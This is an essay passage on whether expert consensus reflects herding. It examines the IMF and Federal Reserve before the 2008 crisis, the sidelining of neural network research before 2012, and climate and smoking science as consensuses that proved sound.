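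The staff also objected that the investigators had given too little weight to missing data, especially on risks that banks kept off their balance sheets. The investigators had argued in their report that the IMF ignored or misread much of the data it did have, such as the growth of credit and household debt. In April 2008 the IMF estimated that financial losses could reach $1 trillion, without any extra data. Missing data would also have been a reason for caution, but the IMF had praised the banks despite lacking it.

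The documents also show less agreement than the word "groupthink" suggests. In 2005 one IMF department warned in an internal review that the most damaging bubbles last until almost everyone believes in a "new paradigm". The 2006 Global Financial Stability Report concluded that financial innovation had made banks more resilient, but most of the staff who reviewed it were unconvinced, as were the management and many board members. Reviewers usually saw drafts late, when the conclusions were largely settled, and their comments changed little. Readers of the published version would have thought the IMF's economists more united than they were.

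### The reception of Rajan's warning

The best-known warning came from Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2005. He argued that managers' pay encouraged them to take risks that rarely go wrong but are disastrous when they do, and that low interest rates strengthened that incentive. A loss of confidence could then stop banks from lending to one another. He thought such a crisis was unlikely, but would be so damaging that governments should prepare for it.

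The audience was hostile, as Rajan later recalled. Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, called the premise of Rajan's paper "largely misguided".

Nobody at the IMF followed up his analysis either, although he was its most senior economist. The explanation investigators heard most often was that colleagues thought the danger improbable because they saw financial markets as inherently stable. Others said that rival departments resented his taking the lead on finance. Neither explanation involves economists hiding their agreement with him. His career did not suffer, and he returned to a professorship at Chicago and later ran India's central bank. But a junior economist who had seen his reception might still have decided to keep quiet.

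### What insiders said in private and did with their own money

If people were only protecting their reputations, they should have sounded more worried in private than in public. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Banerji 2010), a background paper for the inquiry, found that the messages in the IMF board's strictly confidential discussions of the world economy were just as optimistic as the published ones. This suggests that the staff believed them. But the board represents member governments, so a worried economist would have had reason to be careful there too.

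The Federal Reserve's internal records support the same conclusion. Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017), in *Seeing Like the Fed*, used the full transcripts of its interest-rate committee's meetings, which are published after about five years, to study why the committee was so slow to see the crisis coming. *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014), a summary of an earlier version, reports that as late as December 2007 members showed little sign of recognising a serious crisis. In a talk on the research, Fligstein attributed this to their failure to connect housing, banks and the wider economy in a single account. The macroeconomics they used to interpret events had no obvious place for trouble that started in the bond market and spread through banks.

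Golub, Kaya and Reay also read the transcripts for *The Federal Reserve in the Run-Up to the 2008 Financial Crisis*, and found that officials knew about the new kinds of lending and trading but seldom discussed them. For example, the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, a heavily indebted hedge fund, alarmed the Federal Reserve so much in 1998 that it arranged a rescue by private banks. Yet Golub, Kaya and Reay report in a VoxEU column that only 12 of the Federal Reserve's 14,253 public documents from the following decade mentioned the episode.

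Bankers' decisions about their own homes are a more direct test of what they believed. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, asked whether the people who traded mortgage bonds had known that house prices would collapse. They took 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a January 2006 industry conference and traced their home purchases and sales through public records. For comparison, they did the same for 400 share analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. Someone who knew a crash was coming would have sold a house, or at least avoided buying another.

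| Measure | Securitisation managers | Share analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second homes and moves to a more expensive home, per 100 homeowners, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Homes sold and not replaced, per 100 homeowners, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Return lost by trading instead of keeping the homes held in 2000, to the end of 2010 | 3.8 points | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |

The managers bought more homes and sold fewer than the analysts and lawyers did. After adjusting for age and for existing second homes, Cheng and colleagues found that the gap between the managers' and analysts' purchases in 2005 was much too large to be chance. The gap between the managers and the lawyers was less certain. The managers were especially eager to buy in southern California, where the bubble was larger than in New York. Managers at firms that sold mortgage bonds had the most reason to know of any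 defects in them, yet they did worse with their own homes than managers at firms that bought the bonds.

Some managers may have protected themselves in ways that property records do not reveal, such as betting against the shares of housebuilders. The managers also bought different kinds of homes than subprime borrowers did, so they may have known that subprime loans were bad while still expecting prices in their own neighbourhoods to rise. People who receive large bonuses also often buy large houses, which Cheng and colleagues partly accounted for by comparing the managers with share analysts, whose incomes had also risen.

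Their results make it unlikely that most of these managers expected a general housing crash and hid it. But the industry's incentives may still have contributed, since people who profit from a belief may come to hold it sincerely. The results also cannot show whether the managers copied one another or drew the same wrong conclusion from years of rising prices. A preliminary version of the study, *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2012), reported that property lawyers had done better with their homes than the managers, so at least one well-informed group outside Wall Street did not make the same mistake.

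### How often economists foresee recessions

Economic forecasters failed to predict the 2008 recession, as they have failed to predict most recessions. In 2001 Prakash Loungani, an IMF economist, examined 60 recessions from around the world in the 1990s and found that private forecasters had predicted only two of them a year ahead. Zidong An, João Jalles and Loungani later studied 153 recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. The average private forecast in April of the year before had predicted only five of them.

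Part of this record comes from the way forecasters sum up uncertainty in a single number. Suppose that the economy grows by 3% in a normal year and shrinks by 2% in a recession, and that a forecaster sees a 15% chance of recession. Her average expectation is

0.85 × 3% + 0.15 × (−2%) = 2.25%

She forecasts growth although she takes the danger seriously. On these figures, she would forecast a shrinking economy only if she thought the chance of recession was above 60%. A failure to predict a recession is therefore weak evidence of herding. This reasoning does not apply to the IMF's statement in 2007 that risks to the American financial system as a whole appeared low, because that was a claim about the danger itself.

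The spread of forecasts, known as dispersion, is also inconclusive evidence of herding. An, Jalles and Loungani found that private and official forecasts were practically identical. Copying would produce that result, but so would similar models applied to the same published statistics. Formal tests can sometimes distinguish copying from shared models by checking whether forecasters lean towards figures that others have already published. A narrow spread does not guarantee accuracy. In November 2007 the professional forecasters surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% in 2008. It hardly grew that year, and it shrank by about 2.5% in 2009.

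Economists made the opposite mistake in October 2022, when those surveyed by the Wall Street Journal put the chance of an American recession within twelve months at 63% on average. None came, and the economy grew by almost 3% in 2023. The economists had plenty of shared evidence for their pessimism. Inflation had reached its highest level in forty years, the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly, and long-term interest rates had fallen below short-term ones, which had usually happened before earlier recessions. A forecast made with 63% confidence should be wrong more than a third of the time, so this miss does not prove that the estimate was bad. But the episode counts against the idea that economists agree only on good news.

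### The defence that nobody could have known

In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics and asked why nobody had noticed the crisis coming. The British Academy, the national body for the humanities and social sciences, replied in a letter in July 2009. It said that many people had foreseen trouble, though not its form or timing. It blamed "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people" and also mentioned "the psychology of herding". One of the two signatories, the economist Tim Besley, had helped set British interest rates since 2006, so he was partly judging his own work. Ten other economists wrote to the Queen to complain that the Academy had overlooked their profession's preference for mathematical technique over knowledge of the real world.

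Lucas defended the profession in The Economist in August 2009, arguing that economists would never have a model that predicts sudden falls in the value of financial assets. If a trustworthy model predicted that shares would crash next month, their owners would sell today and cause the crash at once. Economists' failure to forecast the date is therefore not evidence of how they formed their views.

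The argument is sound, but it applies only to the timing of a crisis. An engineer who cannot predict an earthquake can still say that a building would not survive one. Economists could have said the same of banks that had borrowed heavily to buy mortgage bonds, and the IMF did say it of several smaller countries. Even so, the difficulty of forecasting limits what warnings can achieve. Suppose a crisis strikes a rich country in 4% of years, and the IMF warns of 80% of crises but also gives a false alarm in 20% of quiet years. Only one warning in seven would then be right, and governments might soon stop listening. The IMF's staff raised this problem when the investigators urged them to emphasise risks more often.

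Defenders can also say that using the same model is not imitation. Lucas's objection to the older models had merit, and an economist could have accepted it without caring what anyone else thought. But once the profession took only one kind of model seriously, a young economist had a practical reason to adopt it, whatever she thought of its treatment of banks. The agreement about banks could then have come partly from conformity in method, even if nobody copied a forecast.

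### Signs on record by 2006

The clearest sign of herding was the shared model. Anyone who read the technical papers could see that the usual models left out banks, and so that economists who relied on them had not tested whether banks were safe. Economists were also more confident than the evidence justified. A team of IMF financial experts noted in 2006 that lenders had little experience of defaults on the new kinds of mortgage. The low default rates that reassured the team's colleagues came mostly from older, safer loans.

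Public warnings were easy to find. The FBI warned of an "epidemic" of mortgage fraud in 2004. In 2005 the economist Robert Shiller compared the housing boom with a long history of prices, and in September 2006 Nouriel Roubini of New York University explained at the IMF how a housing bust could damage the institutions that held the mortgages. But the investigators picked these names after the crisis. A list of all the disasters that economists predicted in 2006 would include many that never happened. The IMF's main worry was a collapse of the dollar, but investors bought dollars for safety when the crisis came.

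There were also recorded signs of pressure on dissenters, at least inside the IMF. A 1995 review of its work on Mexico found that the IMF's culture did not encourage frank discussion of risks, and an outside evaluation in 1999 recommended hiring people with more varied experience to counter conformity. There is less evidence that economists gained by endorsing the banks; securitisation managers plainly did, but they did not write the IMF's reports.

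In 2001 Loungani, an IMF economist, published figures showing that forecasters had failed to predict 58 of the 60 recessions of the 1990s. Anyone reading a reassuring forecast in 2006 could have known about this record.

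## Find out what happened to those who disagreed: neural networks before 2012

Rajan's audience scorned his warning about the banks, but his career did not suffer. Researchers who kept working on neural networks had a harder time. Funders lost interest in the field in the 1960s, and conferences rejected the researchers' papers in the 2000s, but in 2012 the researchers turned out to have been right about a great deal. People often cite the case as an example of a profession punishing its dissenters, but much of what they now say about it comes from the dissenters themselves.

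A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by the strength, or "weight", of the connection, adds up the results, and switches on if the total passes a threshold. Researchers show the network examples with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the weights to improve its answers. For decades most AI researchers preferred symbolic AI, in which programmers instead write facts and rules of reasoning for the computer to follow.

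### What Minsky and Papert proved

The best-known early network was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed at Cornell with money from the US Office of Naval Research. At a press event in July 1958, a simulated version learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and "be conscious of its existence". Marvin Minsky of MIT thought the approach was a dead end. He and his colleague Seymour Papert published their case against it in the 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

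They studied networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. The simplest task that defeats such a network is "exclusive or", or XOR, in which a unit with two inputs must switch on when exactly one of them is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The unit then has to meet four conditions:

- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and must not exceed t, so t cannot be negative.
- With only the first input on, w₁ must exceed t.
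- With only the second input on, w₂ must exceed t.
- With both on, w₁ + w₂ must not exceed t.

If w₁ and w₂ each exceed t, their sum exceeds 2t, which is at least t. The last condition therefore fails whatever the weights are.

Minsky and Papert proved, more generally, that a machine like Rosenblatt's can tell whether the number of active inputs is odd or even only if at least one of its detectors is connected to every input. Rosenblatt's machine had 400 light sensors and a layer of fixed detectors, each connected to at most 40 of them. Connecting a detector to all 400 would defeat the purpose of combining small pieces of local information.

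A perceptron can compute XOR with one extra unit that switches on only when both inputs are on, and then sends a strong negative signal that keeps the output off. Researchers knew in the early 1960s that such "hidden" units would help, but they had no good procedure for training them. Minsky and Papert proved nothing about whether anyone could find one. Olazaran (1991) quotes their short comment on deeper networks in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, a thesis based partly on interviews with both camps. They gave an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem.

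Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that Minsky and Papert, in *Perceptrons*, had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for the final structure. He added that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, so the same failure was not a flaw in a model of human perception. Many AI researchers nevertheless took the book as proof that the whole approach was worthless.

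### Who stopped the money

Minsky told an interviewer in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons, "but our book put a stop to those". He said this before networks came back into fashion, so he was not adjusting his account in response to their return. But the dates Olazaran collected do not fit his claim well. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University moved into signal processing in the mid-1960s. A group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute gave up networks when its funding ran out in 1966 and turned to building a robot using symbolic methods. Neither group had found a good way to train networks with several layers.

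Rosenblatt carried on, but he was already short of money before the book came out. The Office of Naval Research gave grants of about $40,000 to $50,000, while the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could give millions. Marvin Denicoff of the naval office told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before 1969. Denicoff's colleague Marshall Yovits, who had funded the perceptron, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time. At a memorial in July 1971, after Rosenblatt had died in a boating accident, a head of division at Cornell blamed the lack of money on a recent law that limited Pentagon funding to research with a direct military use.

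These facts do not entirely clear Minsky and Papert, because their arguments had circulated since the mid-1960s. Opinions about perceptrons also affected funding. Charles Rosen, who led the robot project, recalled that he needed up to two years to persuade ARPA to fund it, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons and knew his group had worked on them.

Symbolic AI had no such trouble. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) cites an estimate that a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI research money from ARPA and the Air Force between 1964 and 1974. The circle also had access to the largest computers.

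Recent historical work suggests that neural networks lost ground while AI as a whole was expanding, which makes a general shortage of money a less likely explanation for their decline. Haigh (2023), in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, describes a community that grew steadily through the 1970s, the decade that popular histories call an "AI winter". His slides from a later talk include a count that rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. He told the podcast network TWiT that the idea of a deep freeze came mainly from insiders at a few privileged laboratories that had lost funding. *Between the Booms* (2024), published in Communications of the ACM, suggests that AI became more interesting after the next bust, in the late 1980s, once people stopped caring about it.

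Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the "official" reading of Minsky and Papert's proofs prevailed because symbolic AI had become an established institution with control over resources. He has good evidence that people credited their book with proving more than it did. His explanation is harder to test because he assumes from the start that one side's technical superiority results from how a controversy ends and never causes that ending, so even a correct verdict would look like a victory for the side with more allies.

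### Revival and second decline

The missing training procedure was backpropagation. It measures the error in a network's output, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed, and adjusts each connection's weight slightly to reduce the error. Seppo Linnainmaa formulated the method in 1970, a year after *Perceptrons*, and Paul Werbos did in 1974, but David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. Their circle called its approach "parallel distributed processing" because "connectionism", the usual name for research on neural networks, had a bad reputation.

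Sceptics were at first unmoved by the enthusiasm for neural networks. In 1987 Tomaso Poggio, a vision researcher at MIT, joked that a virus infected brain scientists every twenty years and made them wildly enthusiastic about a new idea. The idea had been perceptrons in the 1960s, he said, and now it was connectionism. By 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs had trained a network to read handwritten postcodes. In the early 2000s banks were using the technology to read between 10% and 20% of all cheques in the United States.

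Neural networks became very popular in the early 1990s, then lost ground to support vector machines, a method introduced in 1992 that worked very well on small data sets. Support vector machines also had a mathematical advantage in training, which is the search for the weights that give the lowest error. Their errors form a single bowl (the problem is "convex"), so the search is certain to reach the bottom. A neural network's errors form many dips, and the search may stop in a shallow one. LeCun replied that if a method works without a guarantee, the theory needs to change. Like macroeconomists' insistence on models that met Lucas's objection, the demand for convexity had a sound reason behind it but excluded work that failed to meet it.

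Participants remember the years from 1995 to 2007 as a terrible time, and one researcher told Cardon and colleagues that the field "went through a colossal winter". Yet when Cardon and colleagues compared how often scientists cited publications on neural networks and on symbolic AI, they found that neural networks moved clearly ahead in the mid-1990s. That comparison leaves out support vector machines, the networks' main rival by then, and includes citations by engineers who used networks as a tool, so neural networks could have been popular in science as a whole while machine learning specialists looked down on them.

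### What the dissenters suffered

The most dramatic accounts come from interviews. A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that until 2010 you could not publish a paper if you said you were making a neural network. LeCun's papers were "refused at the CVPR", the main computer vision conference, and when he was a guest professor at the researcher's laboratory, nobody wanted to have lunch with him. In 2007 NIPS, the leading machine learning conference, rejected papers from LeCun and his allies. They organised their own meeting in a Vancouver hotel and drove people to it.

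The winners gave these accounts after 2012, when having been rejected had become a mark of distinction. Documents from before the reversal are better evidence. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), by the Microsoft researchers Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, is the most useful. It reports that the organisers of NIPS pointed out in 2000 that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while papers with "support vector machines" were more likely to be. The pattern doesn't prove bias, since the papers on networks may have been worse, but the organisers noted it twelve years before the reversal and had no reason to invent it.

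Simard and colleagues also showed that neural networks were still competitive. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, their best network misread 0.4%, the lowest rate they knew of, while the best support vector machine in their comparison misread 0.6%. Part of the network's advantage came from extra training examples, which the researchers made by distorting the images to imitate the wobble of a hand. With the simpler distortions used for the support vector machine, their network also misread 0.6%. A fair reader in 2003 would have concluded that the two methods were about equally good on small images, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks were obsolete.

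Early in 2012, LeCun wrote to the organisers of CVPR to withdraw a paper after hostile reviews. He said his system had beaten all published results on three standard data sets, and complained that the reviewers had faulted it for learning what to look for instead of relying on features designed by hand. He was angry, but he wrote the letter months before the result that vindicated him.

Other facts suggest that the dissenters were punished less severely than legend has it. LeCun had been a programme chair of the same conference in 2006. Cardon and colleagues write that the group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had support only from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds small international groups working on long-term questions. CIFAR's programme under Hinton began in 2004 and helped hold the group together, but Microsoft was already paying for work on neural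 networks in 2003. The dissenters had trouble publishing and finding allies, but the best known of them kept good jobs.

### The 2012 result

ImageNet was a collection of hand-labelled photographs. In its annual competition, programs trained on 1.2 million pictures and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each picture. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students at Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network. The right answer was not among its five guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next best team. Without extra training pictures, its error rate was still only 16.4%.

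The vision researcher who described the announcement to Cardon and colleagues remembered the scores as 17% and 27%. The numbers are slightly wrong, but he was right about the size of the gap. Because researchers could check the result, most of those in computer vision switched to neural networks within a few years, and the field did not have to wait for a new generation to replace them.

According to the same witness, someone asked LeCun whether the models were really different from those he had invented in the 1980s, and he said they were exactly the same. He was exaggerating, since Krizhevsky's network included several newer techniques, but the main differences were more data and faster computers.

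### A fair reading of poor results

LeCun's answer supports both sides. If the old idea was good enough to win in 2012, researchers had been wrong to write it off, but if it won only because of new data and machines, they had been right that it performed poorly without them. Patrick Winston, who spent his career in symbolic AI at MIT, said in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* that there were "no impressive results until computers grew up". He had his own field to defend, but some of his opponents agreed with him about the facts. One of Cardon and colleagues' interviewees said that only five laboratories in the world could get networks to work at all. He recalled LeCun presenting a ten-layer network that did no better than its rivals and blaming a lack of data.

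In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. An ordinary computer of the 1970s carried out one instruction after another, which suited symbolic programs. A neural network needs a huge number of small multiplications, most of which can happen at once. A reader's comment on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a LessWrong essay, points out that an ordinary computer reuses one small arithmetic circuit for everything, while a machine with separate circuits for all of a network's connections would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. The graphics chips that manufacturers later developed for video games happened to do many multiplications at once, and Krizhevsky trained his network on two of them.

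On this account, the experts could agree without herding because they all used the same kind of computer, on which networks performed poorly. But ARPA gave symbolic researchers privileged access to computers, partly on the basis of reputation, so luck does not explain who received them. Hooker's argument also implies that the success of neural networks doesn't prove they were always the best idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers, the networks behind today's language models, could lead researchers to neglect rival methods that may be better in the long run.

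The hardware explanation is strongest for the second decline. ImageNet appeared only in 2009, and a neural network won the ImageNet competition in 2012. The explanation is weaker for the 1970s. Backpropagation was available by 1974, and small problems such as XOR did not need a supercomputer, yet the method became widely known only in 1986. Some of the delay probably came from neglect, because few people were looking for a way to train networks that most of the field had dismissed.

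### How neglect protects itself

When funders decide that an approach has no future, they also stop paying for the experiments that could prove them wrong. Public evidence can break a mistaken cascade, but this kind of mistake leaves less of that evidence. By contrast, people can still test a false factual claim while it is widely believed. The belief that Iraq had weapons did not stop inspectors from searching for them, and advice to eat less fat did not stop researchers from running trials.

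A lack of successes is weak evidence against an approach when few projects have tried it. Suppose that each well-equipped project has a 10% chance of a striking success if the approach is promising and no chance if it is worthless, and that a funder thinks the two equally likely. If she funds 20 projects and all of them fail, she should lower her estimate that the approach is promising from 50% to 11%, because a promising approach would fail 20 times in a row only 12% of the time. If she funds only two and both fail, she should lower her estimate only to 45%.

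In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, listed "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" about how intelligence might work as evidence for their approach. They overlooked that neural networks, the main competitor, had received little money for a decade, so the lack of progress there was only weak evidence against them.

This does not mean that neglected ideas are usually good, since those that failed have no famous champions to tell their story. Funders cannot pay for everything, so it was reasonable to give most of the money to methods that worked. The charge of herding is stronger where people treated a conjecture as a proof or judged a paper by its title, because neither mistake saved any money.

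### Signs on record by 2005

The most obvious sign of herding was that much of the case against deeper networks rested on a single source, *Perceptrons*. Readers of the book could see that Minsky and Papert had proved their result only for single-layer networks and were guessing about deeper ones. Backpropagation had disproved the guess by 1986. The NIPS figures from 2000 suggested that reviewers might be penalising dissent. Researchers also assumed that good work used convex methods, and the success of cheque-reading networks should have made them doubt this.

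One sign of herding was missing, because AI researchers did not ignore the failures of the symbolic approach. The market for "expert systems", programs built from specialists' rules, collapsed in the late 1980s, and by the early 1990s symbolic AI had lost much of its prestige.

Simard and colleagues also wrote in 2003 that the quality of a learning system depends mainly on the size and quality of its training set, and that computers were about thirty times faster than those used in similar experiments eight years before. A reader could have concluded that networks would improve as data and computing power grew. But nobody could check this on a million labelled photographs, because ImageNet did not yet exist.

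## Run the same checks on consensuses that held up: climate, smoking and HIV

In 1993 John Maddox, the editor of Nature, refused to print a reply from Peter Duesberg, a Berkeley biologist who denied that HIV causes AIDS. Conference reviewers later also turned away neural network researchers. The neural network researchers were right and Duesberg was wrong, so an outsider could not have known from rejection alone which dissenters to believe.

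A warning sign is useful only if it turns up more often when experts are wrong than when they are right. Suppose a critic thinks a consensus is equally likely to be right or wrong, then finds in it a sign that occurs in 80% of mistaken consensuses. She should raise her estimate that the experts are wrong to 80% if the sign occurs in only 20% of sound consensuses, but keep it at 50% if the sign occurs in 80% of those too. Someone who studies only failures, as Jervis complained the Iraq inquiries did, never learns how often the sign occurs in sound consensuses.

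Critics have accused climate scientists, cancer researchers and AIDS researchers of following one another, and all three groups turned out to be right on the main point. These three hand-picked cases can show that experts may display a sign of herding and still be right, but not how common that sign is among sound consensuses.

### Climate

Climate scientists agree that the Earth is warming and that human emissions are the main cause. Tierney's column on the cascade about dietary fat appeared on 9 October 2007. A blogger who quoted it that month used it against climate scientists, calling "the global warming crusade" the obvious analogy, but gave no evidence that they had copied one another.

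In 2018 the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group that campaigns against climate policies, published a report by the newspaper columnist Christopher Booker. GWPF's *Groupthink leads to dead end* (2018) described it as an account of an "almost flawless example of classical Groupthink". Booker reduced Janis's theory to three rules, which he also promoted in FEE's *Groupthink on Climate Change Ignores Inconvenient Facts* (2018). A group adopts a belief with no proper basis in reality, insists that all sensible people share it, and treats anyone who disagrees with contempt. But the first rule assumes that the belief is wrong, which is what Booker had to prove. DeSmog's *Telegraph Columnist Christopher Booker's Groupthink Report for Climate Science Denial Group GWPF* (2018) replied that he had also doubted the dangers of asbestos and second-hand smoke, which is a reason to distrust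 his judgment but does not answer the charge of groupthink.

The climatologist Judith Curry made a better case. She argued that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the science for the United Nations, was open to cascades because each of its reports builds on earlier ones. She also described strong reputational pressure, and called herself "the poster child for the ostracism" that dissenters face. She compared climate scientists to opinion pollsters, who look for errors in a surprising result but publish an expected one, so the polls end up closer together than chance should allow. She suspected that climate scientists treat disagreements between models and temperature records the same way. She wanted assessments to include teams of contrarians.

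Richard Muller, a Berkeley physicist, had already assembled something close to such a team. He doubted the temperature record, and he told Thorne, in *After Climate Research, Physicist Richard Muller Says "Call Me a Converted Skeptic"*, that he honestly did not know what he would find. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Prominent climate change denier now admits he was wrong*, much of the money came from a foundation of Charles Koch, an oil billionaire who had often backed groups that deny climate change. Muller (2012), in *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic*, explains how his project, Berkeley Earth, tested four objections:

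- Cities trap heat, so growing cities might have raised the readings. The team repeated the analysis with rural stations alone.
- Earlier groups had used fewer than 20% of the available stations. The team used nearly all of them.
- Many stations were badly sited. The team analysed good and poor ones separately.
- Scientists might have adjusted the data to suit their expectations. The team automated the whole process.

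None of these problems had distorted the result much. Muller found that land temperatures had risen by about 0.8°C in 50 years, and that earlier estimates of the rate of warming were correct. Curry herself thought Berkeley Earth's method seemed objective.

Muller's evidence on the cause was weaker. His team found that the long-term rise in temperature matched carbon dioxide levels far better than it matched solar activity, but he acknowledged that a good match does not prove causation. Forecasts are a better test, because nobody can adjust them to fit temperatures that have not yet occurred.

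Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), compared 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 with what happened afterwards. Ten matched the observed warming within the margin of error, four were too warm and three too cool. But a model can contain the right physics and still miss because its users guessed wrongly how much greenhouse gas people would emit. So Hausfather and colleagues also compared how strongly temperatures responded to a given "forcing", the extra heat that gases and other human influences trap, in watts per square metre:

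warming for doubled carbon dioxide = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched. The best-known miss is the middle scenario presented by James Hansen of NASA in 1988, which overstated warming up to 2017 by about 54%. The scenario's forcing grew 27% faster than actual forcing. Correcting for that leaves an error of about 21% (1.54/1.27), which is within the margin.

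The projections from the early 1970s were risky predictions, because scientists then thought the world had been cooling for decades. Some were accurate partly by luck. They left out the time the oceans take to warm, which made their response too strong, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too weak. The two errors largely cancelled. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, calls the accuracy of the best early projection, from 1972, "somewhat fortuitous". One of Hausfather's co-authors, Gavin Schmidt, runs the NASA institute where Hansen built his model, so their paper was not an outside check like Muller's, although the team published its data and code.

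Temperatures have since moved closer to Hansen's middle scenario. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, puts warming since 1984 at 0.23°C per decade, compared with 0.29°C in that scenario. Newer models have erred in both directions. In Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* (December 2025), Hausfather found that models from about 2004 reproduce the warming since 1970 almost exactly, while the average of the latest generation warms about 25% too fast. But over the past 15 years the world has warmed about 0.4°C per decade, faster than most models predicted. He thinks natural swings probably explain part of that.

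The latest models also give some reason to doubt Curry's comparison of modellers with pollsters. Several research groups published models that were much more sensitive to carbon dioxide than any before, and the IPCC made its own lower projections instead of accepting the models' average. Modellers who wanted to agree with one another would probably not have published such outliers.

The critics were right about some things. Muller still rejected a claim that the Himalayan glaciers could melt by 2035, which the IPCC had printed in 2007 and disowned in 2010. *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025*, by the sceptical climatologist Roy Spencer, shows that all 39 models he examined simulate faster warming high above the tropics than balloons and satellites have measured. Natural variability may account for part of the gap, but an error in the same direction in 39 models suggests that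 they share a fault, even though the experts were right about the main claim.

### Smoking and lung cancer

In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, reported that lung cancer patients were more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. Ronald Fisher, one of the century's most influential statisticians, objected. In letters collected in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959), he accused the researchers of "excessive confidence that the solution has already been found" and complained that louder announcements had replaced further work. He was describing two of the seven warning signs: confidence without new evidence, and contrary evidence explained away.

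Fisher's main alternative was that the same genes might make people both want to smoke and develop cancer. In records he obtained of male twins in Germany, smoking habits were distinctly different in 12 of 51 identical pairs and 16 of 31 non-identical pairs. A critic replied that identical twins might simply copy each other more, so Fisher found British data on 27 identical pairs separated at or soon after birth. Four of those pairs differed, compared with five of the 26 pairs who had grown up together. This was good evidence that genes influence smoking, but Fisher had no evidence that those genes cause lung cancer.

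Fisher also pointed to an awkward finding about inhaling. If smoke causes lung cancer, smokers who inhale should get the disease more often. But in Doll and Hill's data, about 62% of the male smokers with lung cancer inhaled, compared with 68% of those without it. Fisher joked that inhaling must protect people, and accused the researchers of saying as little about the finding as possible. But a British Medical Journal editorial, *Cigarettes and cancer* (1950), had discussed it when it first appeared. E. Cuyler Hammond's later study of about a million Americans found the opposite pattern, with the most lung cancer among men who inhaled deeply.

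Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, objected to studies that followed smokers and non-smokers over time. He argued that the non-smokers who took part might have been unusually healthy to begin with, and would then have died less often even if smoking was harmless. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959) that, if Berkson was right, the difference in death rates should have faded as the effect of the initial selection wore off. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) recounts that the difference in lung cancer deaths grew instead.

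Their reply to Fisher was a calculation of how strong a hidden cause would have to be. Smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that some trait X multiplies the risk by k. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who have X and p₀ the share of non-smokers. Then smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk is

[1 + (k − 1)p₁] / [1 + (k − 1)p₀]

The top of this fraction cannot exceed k and the bottom cannot be less than 1, so k must be at least nine. X must also be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, because the fraction would equal p₁/p₀ without the two 1s, and adding 1 to the top and bottom of a fraction greater than one makes it smaller. These are minimums, and X usually has to have a much stronger effect. If 10% of non-smokers had X, then even if every smoker had it, X would have to multiply the risk by 81,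 since 81/(0.9 + 8.1) = 9. Heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk of non-smokers, so X would have to be at least 60 times as common among them.

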